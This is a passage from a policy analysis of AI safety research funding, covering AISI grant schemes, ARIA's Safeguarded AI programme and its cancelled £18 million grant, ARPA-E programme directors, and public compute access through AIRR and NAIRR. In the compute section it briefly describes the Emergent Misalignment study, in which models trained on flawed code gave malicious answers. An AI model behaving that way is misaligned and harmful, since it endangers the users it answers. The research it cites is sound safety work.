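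A funder naturally advertises its most famous winners, and the other 57 may include many newcomers. But another reason for caution is that applications came from 42 countries and the 60 winning projects from only eight, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. These totals could mean that applicants elsewhere had weaker proposals or that reviewers trusted familiar institutions more.

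It is also hard to tell how much a typical winner received. The coalition's total had grown to £27 million by February 2026, an average of £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. The original £15 million would give an average of £250,000. But the support offered included computing credits as well as cash, and possibly investment in companies, so neither average is reliable unless AISI reports each type of support separately.

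Official descriptions of the £27 million don't quite agree either. In February, AISI called it the total funding "available" for alignment research, and the government said it "will now be made available" and promised a second round, so some of the money might have been for later projects. But AISI later stated on the scheme's main web page, *The Alignment Project*, that it had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round alone.

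### The missing second round

When it announced the winners in February 2026, AISI promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said this. By 13 August, AISI had changed the main page, without giving a reason, to say that it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, although it did expect to run further grant programmes for academics.

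The Straits Times reported an additional £120 million for AISI in the October Budget but did not mention grants or the Alignment Project. AISI could use some of the new money for another round of grants, but the government has not promised one.

Much of the value of competitive calls comes from repeating them. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and resubmit them in a later round, but a researcher who spent the spring of 2026 revising had no round to enter that summer. Universities will also be reluctant to build teams around a fund that may open only once.

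### AISI's smaller schemes

The Systemic Safety Grants, the first that AISI ran, covered risks from using AI in hospitals, financial markets, transport and other systems that society depends on. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* sets out a plan to make about 20 exploratory awards and invite larger bids later. AISI ran the competition with two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK.

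AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes a different selection process from the Alignment Project's. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to a shortlist of 82. An expert panel assessed these, and AISI chose the final 20, which received up to £200,000 each for 12 months of work. If every project received the maximum, the awards would total £4 million, which matches the first-phase figure on Granted AI, a grant-listing website. The site also puts the whole fund at £8.5 million, but it is a weak source for that figure.

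The winning projects show how much the wording of a call matters. One team studied how AI agents might compete or collude in games, and another looked at whether AI models can work out where a photograph was taken. Others dealt with AI in the courts, the risks of using artificial data to develop self-driving cars, and training for union workers. Most of these subjects are not closely related to the danger of losing control of an advanced AI system, but they fit AISI's request for research on society's resilience. A minister who wants work on a narrower problem has to name it in the call.

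AISI opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million for work on AI security, including misuse of AI and attacks on AI systems. AISI's *Grants* gives a range of £50,000 to £200,000 per project. Universities and non-profits could apply, but companies could not. The stages resembled those of the Alignment Project, and a team could expect a decision in about ten weeks at most. The fund considered applications as they arrived, which suits a field that changes quickly but makes proposals harder to compare. Reviewers must decide on a proposal in April without seeing the better one that may arrive in June.

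The Challenge Fund also had an explicit additionality condition, under which proposals were supposed to offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right aim for a public funder, but AISI would struggle to check it, because every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the grant and a reviewer can rarely prove otherwise.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
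|---|---|---|---|
| Total | At least £4 million if all awards were the maximum; £8.5 million according to Granted AI | £5 million | £27 million, possibly including credits |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in the first three months | Over 800 |
| Shortlist | 82 (about 27%) | – | 101 (about 13%) |
| Funded | 20 (about 7% of applications) | – | 60 (about 7.5% of applications) |
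| Status | Closed after the first 20 awards | Opened in March 2025; by August, AISI was encouraging unsuccessful applicants to try the Alignment Project | Closed; AISI thought a similar scheme unlikely in 2026 |

The Systemic Safety Grants and the Alignment Project had almost the same overall success rate, but they rejected applicants at different stages. About 24% of the teams on the Systemic Safety shortlist won funding, compared with 59% in the Alignment Project. A small shortlist gives each shortlisted team a better chance and makes it practical to assign each one a sponsor. But it also gives the first reviewers more power, and a good proposal that they misread never reaches the panel.

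### Calls in the US, Canada and the EU

The nearest American equivalent was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in 2023. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, provided part of the money. The programme funded research on making machine-learning systems safe enough to use where mistakes are dangerous. Applicants had to consider the safety of the whole system, not just one component. The NSF also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of making a system better at its ordinary task. That condition is useful because almost any improvement to an AI model can be described as making it safer.

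NSF grants are easier on a university's cash flow than AISI grants. The university draws money as it needs it and reports on the project once a year, without having to earn each month's payment. But the last deadline in the 2023 call was in January 2024, so researchers looking for money now can't apply to it.

Canada has put some of its support through the Alignment Project, a British funding call. The federal government's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million over five years for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs the institute's research programme. According to Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, CIFAR's programme funded four Canadian researchers as part of the Alignment Project, including Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who work on making advanced AI systems more trustworthy and secure. A smaller country that joins a British call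 can support its own researchers without organising a competition, but it depends on the other government's timetable and loses the opportunity if the next round doesn't open.

The EU funds most of its research calls through Horizon Europe, which runs until the end of 2027. Its standard terms for collaborative projects differ from AISI's in almost every practical respect. A project normally needs at least three organisations from three countries. The European Commission pays a large advance at the start, adds a flat 25% to most direct costs for overheads, and holds back some of the money until the end. Applicants usually wait about eight months between the deadline and a signed agreement, whereas AISI planned to announce decisions within ten weeks of its deadline. A small AI safety group would find the EU's payments much easier to manage, but might never receive them because it must first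 find two foreign partners and then wait most of a year.

### Short projects, slow hiring and cash flow

AISI recommended that Alignment Project grants generally last six to 24 months, but only four to six months for projects it funded directly. Four months may be enough to test a safeguard on a new model if the team already has the software and the people, but it is too short for most projects that need to hire staff first.

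Suppose a professor wins a six-month grant and needs a postdoctoral researcher. If the university takes three months to advertise the post, interview candidates and wait for the successful one to leave her old job, half the project is over before she arrives, and she would be moving to a new city for three months of work. Most good candidates would refuse, so the professor would either hire someone already in the department or do the work himself.

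Applicants raised this problem at AISI's webinar in August 2025. AISI replied that they could include recruitment time in the project's timetable and, if necessary, start later, for example in March 2026. It also promised not to reject a strong proposal solely because the team needed to hire. This is a reasonable answer for longer projects. For a six-month project, a later start gives the professor time to recruit, but he can still offer only a six-month contract. The grant could pay a PhD student to work on the project, but it could not fund a full four-year PhD.

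Payment in arrears is hardest on small organisations. Suppose a charity spends £20,000 a month on a project and sends its claim at the end of each month. If AISI takes a month to check and pay the claim, the charity will have spent £40,000 of its own money before it receives anything. If the charity misses a milestone and AISI holds back the first payment for another month, that rises to £60,000. A large university could easily cover this, but a charity with £50,000 in reserves couldn't pay its staff.

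The Challenge Fund was originally worse, because AISI planned to pay only after a project was complete. A team with a £200,000 grant would have had to finance the whole project itself until then. After three months of feedback, AISI switched to monthly payments to help smaller organisations' cash flow. The Alignment Project used monthly payments from the start, so AISI seems to have learned from that feedback.

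An advance would solve most of the remaining problem, and the EU shows that a public funder can pay one routinely. It would weaken the government's power to stop paying. If AISI gave the charity three months' money at the start, it would risk £60,000 of a £240,000 grant on a team that might fail at once. That seems modest, especially after a financial check, a specialist's review and a panel's approval. AISI could also limit advances to organisations with small reserves. It already allows them in exceptional circumstances, but a charity can't rely on an exception when deciding whether to apply.

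These terms favour teams that already have staff and an employer with financial reserves. Universities can provide both partly because of their block grants, so a government that replaced those grants with short competitive calls might leave fewer good teams ready to apply.

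## The case for programme directors who choose and redirect projects

AISI's research sponsors help teams improve their proposals and then follow the projects, but a separate panel and board decide who gets the money. Under the programme-director model, one specialist sets a technical goal, chooses the teams, and expands, redirects or ends their work as results come in. The best-known example is DARPA, the US military's research agency, which supported the early research behind the internet and GPS. The US energy department has a similar agency, ARPA-E, and the UK has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

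A panel usually scores each proposal separately and funds those with the highest scores. A director can instead ask which combination of projects is most likely to reach the goal. Suppose a funder has money for three projects. The panel's three favourites each have a 30% chance of success, but they all depend on the same idea, so they succeed or fail together and the chance that at least one works is still 30%. Three lower-ranked projects have a 25% chance each but use unrelated ideas, so the chance that at least one works is 58%. A panel could also allow for overlap, but reviewers who each read a few proposals can't easily see the whole set.

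### The original plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA's main AI safety programme is Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million for the programme. That is nearly as much as AISI's whole budget for 2026/27, though ARIA is spreading it over about three and a half years.

The first director, David Dalrymple, known as davidad, wanted people to be able to use powerful AI without having to trust it, even where mistakes are dangerous. To let an AI run a power grid, for example, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and a safety rule, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout. The AI would design a control system and produce a proof that the system obeys the rule. A small, trusted program would check the proof, and engineers would use the system only if the proof was valid. Dalrymple hoped that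 successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" of this kind.

The plan relies on proofs that can be hard to find but are easy to check. One type of proof uses a quantity that behaves like the energy of a pendulum swinging to a stop. If the quantity is zero only when the grid is stable, and falls from every other state, then any disturbance must die away. An AI might need a long time to find such a quantity, but checking it would take much less work. However, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If the engineers forgot to include ice bringing down power lines, the proof would not cover an ice storm.

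Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas:

| Technical area | Original plan | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, later called Tooling | Create the mathematical languages and software for writing models, safety rules and proofs, and study who should set the rules | ARIA kept it and gave it more money |
| Machine learning | Give £18 million to one non-profit to develop AI that could use these tools | ARIA cancelled it in 2025 |
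| Applications | Test the approach in areas such as energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | ARIA cancelled the second phase in 2026 and moved the focus to cybersecurity |

The theory teams show how a director can choose projects that fit together. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists 22 of them, drawn from small companies, a non-profit, independent researchers and universities including Oxford, Edinburgh and Tallinn. ARIA wanted them to jointly write a dissertation-length document defining the programme's mathematical languages. A panel that ranked each proposal separately would have had no particular reason to choose teams suited to writing a joint document.

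The applications teams started with smaller studies. HASH, a start-up, led a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and then built mathematical models of the chains.

The machine-learning area had two phases. In the first, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In the second, it would choose one organisation to receive the whole £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) was also open to teams that had not taken part in the first, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

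### What ARIA cancelled and why

ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls that, close to the deadline, he told ARIA's chief technology officer and the programme's technical specialist, Nora Ammann, that he would probably select nobody. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call.

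Dalrymple's main reason was that AI companies were improving their models faster than he had expected. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his forecasts, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same pattern. He now expected that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to produce would soon arrive without ARIA's help.

Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling. She adds that ARIA changed the programme partly because countries had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers, so it would concentrate on making society more resilient to AI.

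In the first half of 2026, ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of applications. It let existing projects finish and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. The original plan had assumed that developers might withhold their most dangerous models from the public, in which case gatekeepers could have offered people a safer way to use them. ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false.

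The new applications are mostly in cybersecurity. HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme, showed that software with mathematical proofs of its security could withstand determined attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Such proofs take a lot of work, which grows quickly with the size of the software, but AI might greatly reduce it. ARIA now accepts proposals at any time and reviews them every quarter. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in December 2026, the teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner will attack each system to test it. A director can therefore see within months whether a project is worth continuing.

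Cancelling the £18 million grant is easy to defend, because the grant would have bought very little if AI companies were about to develop the same abilities anyway. An official running an ordinary competitive call would probably have felt obliged to pick a winner, since the call was already open and applicants had done the work.

But the grant was also meant to establish a non-profit with strong governance and security, which companies won't create by improving their own models. The cancellation wasted the time of everyone who had prepared a proposal, and ARIA had paid only the first-phase teams for that work.

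The change of aim is harder to assess. Safer software protects people against attackers who use AI, but it does little to stop an AI company from releasing a dangerous model. ARIA has moved the programme from its "Mathematics for Safe AI" research area to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". A minister who had approved £59 million to promote gatekeepers might reasonably feel that most of the remaining money was now going to a different cause. Supporters would answer that a director who sees that a plan can no longer work should not continue it just to match the original description.

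### When the model suits a field

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Erica Fuchs, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney argue that the programme-director model suits research with a practical mission, where the technology is at an early stage (progress is slow but could speed up greatly) and the existing system of companies and funders is failing to develop good ideas.

Parts of AI safety fit this description well. Few companies would have paid 22 groups of mathematicians to write a common language for safety proofs, and the groups probably wouldn't have organised the work themselves. The machine-learning area met the third condition less and less, because AI companies were spending heavily on models that could write code and proofs. By this test, Dalrymple was right to stop funding that area and keep funding theory.

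Programme directors suit other AI safety research less well. Routine testing of new models needs steady staff more than a bold director. Alignment theory is at an early stage and companies may neglect it, but a director would struggle to set a target for it. An energy director can ask for a battery below a certain price, whereas nobody has an equally clear measure of whether a model's goals match those of its users.

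### What happened at ARPA-E

The best data on directors' choices come from ARPA-E, which hires technical experts as programme directors for three years. Each designs a programme around a target, such as a car battery system for $250 per kilowatt-hour when the usual cost was at least $800. Outside reviewers score the proposals, but the director doesn't have to follow the scores when recommending projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees.

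ARPA-E keeps its reviewers' scores, so Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, could compare the directors' choices with a selection based only on scores. They used 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. For each programme, they ranked the proposals by average score and took as many from the top as the director had chosen. In the battery programme, for example, the director chose nine of 74 proposals, so they compared those with the nine that scored highest. They called a project "promoted" if the director had chosen it even though it was not among the top scorers.

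Of 165 completed projects, 55% were promoted. The figure would have been nearer 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so they agreed with the reviewers more often than by chance. An extra point on the five-point scale made a proposal 19 percentage points more likely to win, compared with 47 percentage points if the directors had followed the ranking.

The directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer had rated very highly, even if another reviewer disliked them. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative". This may be partly luck, since Goldstein and Kearney tested 15 words and reviewers used "creative" in only 2% of their comments.

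The promoted projects did about as well as the others at producing publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment. This is encouraging for supporters of the model, because an ordinary panel would have rejected these projects. But the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. Within the margin of error, promoted projects could be anywhere from about 20 percentage points less likely to 9 points more likely to produce a publication. Projects with an especially low score from one reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application.

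Nobody can know, also, whether the high-scoring proposals that the directors turned down would have done better than the projects they promoted. A director who takes risks is hoping for a few very large successes, which may take decades to appear.

Directors also changed projects already under way. The average project in the sample grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. A project may be extended because it is late, not necessarily as a reward. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that managers can also end a project quickly if it fails to progress.

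*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), an earlier study using the agency's internal data, found that directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This suggests that the directors could recognise weak projects, although a cut may itself disrupt a team and worsen its results.

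The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also judged that directors' independence was important to ARPA-E. They warn in *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, however, that such features do not guarantee success and that the agency was too young for firm conclusions. Their assessment is not fully independent of Goldstein and Kearney's work, because the two did its statistical analysis as consultants. Kearney now works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies, as he discloses in the 2024 paper. Nobody has made a similar comparison for AI safety.

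### Objections to giving one person so much power

Critics say the model depends too much on one person's judgement. A brilliant director may do better than any panel, but a poor one can waste tens of millions of pounds. Supporters reply that a fixed term limits the damage, and that a good agency makes its directors defend their ideas. ARPA-E expects colleagues to attack a director's plan for a new programme. Several former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a pitch was no challenge. If a director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, a different director handles it.

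The story of the £18 million supports both sides. Dalrymple admits that stopping the selection hadn't occurred to him until a colleague suggested it, so he needed someone else's help to see the best option. But everyone in his account worked for ARIA. His successor had also helped to run the programme from the start, which made the handover smooth but leaves her less likely than an outsider to question its basic assumptions.

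A second complaint is that directors make narrow bets. Ammann describes category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, as the programme's bet for connecting different kinds of models. If that bet is wrong, many of the 22 theory teams' projects could fail together, even though the teams look varied. ARPA-E sometimes concentrated its money too. Of the 14 projects in its programme on new semiconductors for power equipment, 11 used gallium nitride, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

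Supporters would say that a government should reduce the risk of backing the wrong approach by hiring several directors with different views. ARIA does this to some extent, as its *Annual Report + Accounts 2024–25* counts nearly 200 funded teams across all its fields. But those teams won't help AI safety much if Safeguarded AI's approach is wrong. A second AI safety director who doubted the value of mathematical proofs would be a better safeguard, though hiring one would cost more, and a small country may not have two suitable candidates.

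Weak outside scrutiny is the most serious of the three problems. An unsuccessful applicant to a competitive call can at least compare the decision with the published criteria. But a director can turn down a good proposal because it doesn't fit the rest of the programme, and the applicant can't easily tell whether that was the real reason. Supporters reply that a director's overall plan is easier to examine than hundreds of separate panel decisions. ARIA published its original thesis, the revised version and its reasons for the revision, so anyone can see that the aim changed.

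Even so, publishing reasons after a decision is different from letting someone test them. The new focus on secure software is close to the earlier work of Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS at DARPA and became ARIA's chief executive after the cancellation. This may be fine, since she knows the field and cyberattacks using AI are an urgent problem. But an outside reviewer would want to know which other uses of the money ARIA considered.

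### How an outsider could judge a change of direction

A good result doesn't prove that a decision was wise, because the director may have been lucky. Outsiders need to know what the director believed at the time and what happened afterwards. For the £18 million, a useful record would include:

- the original forecasts of what AI models would be able to do, with dates;
- the number and quality of the applications, and the reviewers' opinions if there were any;
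- the other options, such as a smaller grant or a six-month delay, and why ARIA rejected them;
- a list of tasks that the non-profit was supposed to make possible, with the director's estimate of when ordinary models would do them;
- what the £18 million paid for instead, and what came of it.

The fourth item matters most, because Dalrymple's argument depended on it. He said only that "many" of the capabilities would come "soon", which is too vague to check. If he had predicted that ordinary models would manage eight of ten named tasks by the end of 2026, anyone could now test the prediction. A single forecast wouldn't prove much, but a series would. If a director gives ten such predictions an 80% chance each, about eight should come true.

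By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page marked at least seven of the 22 theory teams as "closed". The label doesn't show whether a team finished its work, ran out of time or lost the director's support. A one-sentence explanation of each closure would help outsiders learn which ideas had failed and keep other researchers from trying them again.

Publishing all this immediately could embarrass applicants or make directors more cautious. ARIA could instead give the full record to an independent reviewer straight away and publish most of it a year or two later. ARPA-E similarly opened its internal data to the National Academies' consultants, who removed identifying details before taking the data away.

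## The case for sharing public computing time widely

The methods described so far all give researchers money. Researchers who experiment on AI models also need processors, and a government that owns a supercomputer can give them time on it. Supporters of broad access want the government to share this time among as many competent researchers as possible, whatever their field, instead of keeping most of it for a few large projects.

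Supporters of wide sharing point out that many useful experiments are small. A researcher studying how a model can be tricked can download an existing model instead of building one, retrain it slightly and run it thousands of times with different instructions, which might take a few processors for a few weeks. She can't do the study without those processors, whereas the same hours would make little difference to a team that already has a million processor hours.

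Small allocations also need only a quick review, because giving one to a hopeless project wastes very little. Isambard-AI, the largest of the UK's AIRR supercomputers, has 5,448 GPUs, so the whole machine could supply an allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours in less than two hours.

Another argument is that the government has already bought the machines. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, and any hour it spends idle is lost. If a GPU and its cooling use one kilowatt, and electricity costs 25p per kilowatt-hour, a project using 10,000 GPU-hours adds £2,500 to the operator's electricity bill. At the £2 an hour assumed earlier, the same time would be worth £20,000. Computing time is also more valuable when used early, because newer machines soon overtake old ones. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of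 supercomputers in the year to November 2026.

This last argument holds only while the machine has unused time. Once it is full, each new project delays or replaces another, so its benefits have to be weighed against what the other team would have done with those hours.

### The AIRR's access routes

The AIRR offers time on Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and on Zenith at the University of Cambridge. Zenith replaced an older Cambridge machine, Dawn, in UKRI's calls in October 2026. UKRI runs the application routes with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which has taken over this work from DSIT. None of the four routes below provides cash.

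| Route | GPU-hours per project | Who can apply | Time to use them | Assessment | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | UK-based researchers in universities, businesses and other organisations | 3 months | Light review by an official, in fortnightly batches; partial lottery, with priority for new users | Open, no deadline |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | UK-registered micro, small and medium businesses | 3 months | Light review by an official, usually weekly | Open, no deadline |
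| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | UK researchers in universities, businesses and other organisations; university leaders must be lecturers or equivalent | 6 months | Review by other applicants, then a partial lottery | Closed on 16 January 2026 |
| AI open access call | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | As for Innovator, including the public sector | 6 or 12 months | Review by other applicants, then a partial lottery | Closed on 17 July 2026 |

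A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours can run 64 processors for about six and a half days, or four or five processors for the whole three months. A Rapid Access award provides twice as many GPU-hours. The largest Innovator award, 150,000 GPU-hours, can run about 34 processors continuously for six months. The maximum in the open access call, 1,400,000 GPU-hours, could run about 320 processors continuously for six months, or 160 for a year.

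**Gateway** is for people who are new to supercomputers or want to test their software before asking for more time. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a member of the delivery team checks whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce, and how it supports government priorities. The team then sorts applications into three tiers. It gives computing time to the top tier first, drawing lots if there isn't enough for everyone. If any hours remain, it may offer them to the middle tier, again partly by lot. Successful applicants should be able to start about a month after applying.

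**Rapid Access** is quicker still. UKRI aims to give a business access within two weeks, after checking that the project is in scope, that the computing would help and that the compliance information raises no concerns. The route is closed to university researchers, but a start-up building a tool to detect attacks on AI models could use it because it supports products not yet on the market.

Innovator was the next step up, with 2 million GPU-hours to share. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* describes a safeguard against giving large awards to teams that can't use them. UKRI expected applicants to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial and held back the full award until the team showed that its software worked at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours.

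The **open access call** offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, all on Isambard-AI, and covered the research that Innovator had supported. According to the government's guidance, *AI open access call*, applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their research couldn't progress without more of them. The call favoured certain fields, such as fusion energy and medical research.

UKRI used distributed peer review for both of the larger routes, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. Each applicant reviews about five, and anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own chance of an award. To remove the temptation to mark rivals down, UKRI assigns proposals so that reviewers' scores can't affect the ranking of their own applications.

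A small award can therefore lead to a larger one. A postdoctoral researcher can lead a Gateway project, learn how the machine works and collect results that help a senior colleague apply for more time. By November 2026, however, the larger awards under these routes were closed. The last deadline had passed in July, and the government's *AI Research Resource* page linked to UKRI guidance only for Gateway and Rapid Access. A university team that finished a Gateway project that autumn could apply for another 10,000 GPU-hours, but only for a separate piece of work.

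### What safety researchers could do with each amount

A Gateway award is enough for most experiments that retrain an existing model. For example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues, trained models on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws, and some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One of the models was open and had 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If each training run of this kind took eight processors five hours, a Gateway award would cover 250 runs, so a team could vary the examples, try several models and repeat each test to see whether the effect was due to chance.

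A small company could use Rapid Access to develop a safeguard. *Llama Guard* (2023), by Inan, Upasani, Chi and colleagues at Meta, describes a model that labels dangerous requests and answers so that a chatbot can refuse them. Meta trained it on a single machine with eight GPUs. An award of 20,000 GPU-hours would be more than enough to run a machine of that size for the full three months.

Training a model from scratch takes much more. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, and then tested whether an attacker could easily teach the finished model what it had missed. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed:

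operations = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²

If a modern GPU performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, each model takes about 16,000 GPU-hours. Even one model would be too big for Gateway, but a comparison of five, each with different text removed, would need about 80,000 GPU-hours and fit within an Innovator award.

The largest awards in the open access call would let a team check whether such a result also holds for larger models. By the same rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 290,000 GPU-hours. The maximum award would cover four such runs, if the team could persuade reviewers that the work fit one of the call's scientific priorities.

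These estimates leave out failed runs, which can easily double the total. Even so, they support part of the case for broad access, since a researcher can learn something important about a model's safety with 10,000 GPU-hours. They also show the limits of small awards. If ten teams each receive a Gateway award, they have 100,000 GPU-hours between them, but no team has enough to train even one of the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

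### NAIRR and its mixture of public and private computers

NAIRR, the US programme, spreads its support even more widely. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024, using mostly existing machines and services. More than a dozen other federal agencies contributed, along with 28 companies, non-profits and other partners.

According to NSF's list of contributions, the Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer. Nvidia promised $30 million of support, including $24 million of cloud computing, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and AI's effects on society.

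OpenAI's contribution is much smaller than the other two, but it provides access to closed models, which a public supercomputer can't. A researcher can download an open model and run it on Isambard-AI, but she can use a closed commercial model only through the company's own service. To test the safeguards on a leading closed model, she needs credits or a special agreement with the company, however many GPU-hours she has.

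NSF's first call for NAIRR projects closed in March 2024 and gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, among other subjects. After that, researchers could submit a short proposal at any time, choosing the machine or service they wanted from a catalogue. Reviewers considered new proposals about once a month, which is slower than Rapid Access but much easier to plan around than a call that opens once a year.

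The NAIRR pilot connected over 400 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first 18 months, and the total reached about 900 after two and a half years. That is an average of about 22 a month in the first 18 months and about 42 a month in the following year. NSF puts the number of research projects alone at over 800. One of NAIRR's four aims is to improve the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI, but these totals include every field that uses AI, so they don't show how much safety research the pilot has supported.

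The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced a permanent NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch (2026), writing for the San Diego centre in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*, confirms that it received $35 million over five years, the maximum set in NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

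The $35 million pays for a single website where people can find and request resources, and for user support, training and coordination among the providers. NSF ruled out using it to acquire or operate the main computers, or to do research, so it won't buy any GPU-hours for researchers. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years and could renew the award for another five years.

An average of $7 million a year is a substantial sum for running a service that owns no supercomputer, and it suggests NSF learned from the pilot that researchers need more than an account to use shared computing. But NAIRR still depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. If a company withdraws its credits, the operations centre can help the affected researchers move to another service, though it can't buy them replacement computing time.

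EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, offers computing time in tiers similar to the AIRR's. In 2025 it offered companies 5,000 GPU-hours through its "Playground" route, up to 50,000 through "Fast Lane" and more through a large-scale route. It aimed to grant access within two, four and ten working days respectively, faster than the AIRR. Academic researchers had a separate "AI for Science" call with several deadlines a year. Both systems gave small businesses a faster route than they gave university researchers, who do much of the published work on AI safety.

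### What academics have and what they say they need

In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues published *$100K or 100 Days*, a study of whether academics could train language models with the computers they had. They surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth could use the most advanced GPUs of the time, such as Nvidia's H100. Most had one to eight GPUs.

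Khandelwal and his co-authors then measured what researchers could do with so little. The makers of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. With better software settings, four GPUs could do the same training in 18 days. That reduces the total from about 4,600 GPU-hours to 1,700, so a Gateway award would cover five complete training runs.

Both sides can use this result. It shows that modest resources go further than many academics assume, which favours small allocations, but also that part of the shortage is in engineering skill, which more GPU-hours won't fix. The survey was small, and people with the strongest feelings about the subject may have been more likely to answer. It is also two years old, and the models that safety researchers want to study have since grown.

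In November 2026, BIST published an evaluation by London Economics, a consultancy, of the AIRR's early operation. Salmon reports that researchers at 43 UK universities had used the AIRR for 414 projects. The vast majority of users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources it took to get access, and about two-fifths said the AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services.

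These are good results, but they come from people who were given computing time. A researcher whom UKRI turned down, or who gave up on the application form, might rate the process differently. The respondents were also judging their own work, and an "innovation" could be anything from a better cancer test to a minor piece of software.

BIST also commissioned Technopolis, another consultancy, to estimate future demand. Its survey found that almost half of users ran their work on local or private clusters, and that academics relied on national machines for just under a third of their computing. Technopolis warned that its respondents probably included too many people who already used national facilities, which would exaggerate the importance of those facilities. Technopolis' questionnaire, *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, also asked for one response per organisation or research group,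 so a laboratory of 40 people could count the same as a professor with two students.

The estimates of total demand are less convincing. Technopolis put current UK demand at 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of it. But 15% of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours, and Isambard-AI can supply only about 48 million a year even if every processor runs all the time. The two figures can't both describe computing that researchers receive from public machines, so they are a poor basis for deciding how much the AIRR needs to grow until it is clear what each one measures.

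Technopolis also found that references to AI in publications had grown fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200% over five years. It concluded that demand will probably spread across many subjects. This supports sharing the machines widely, though a subject that starts with very few papers mentioning AI can triple its total and still need little computing. A historian who uses AI to read old handwriting may need only one GPU, while a single safety team might want 64.

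### Full queues and idle processors

The argument about machines already paid for depends on their having spare capacity, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity for its users in the period it studied. But every call for time on Isambard-AI in its first year drew more requests than it could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs across the UK*.

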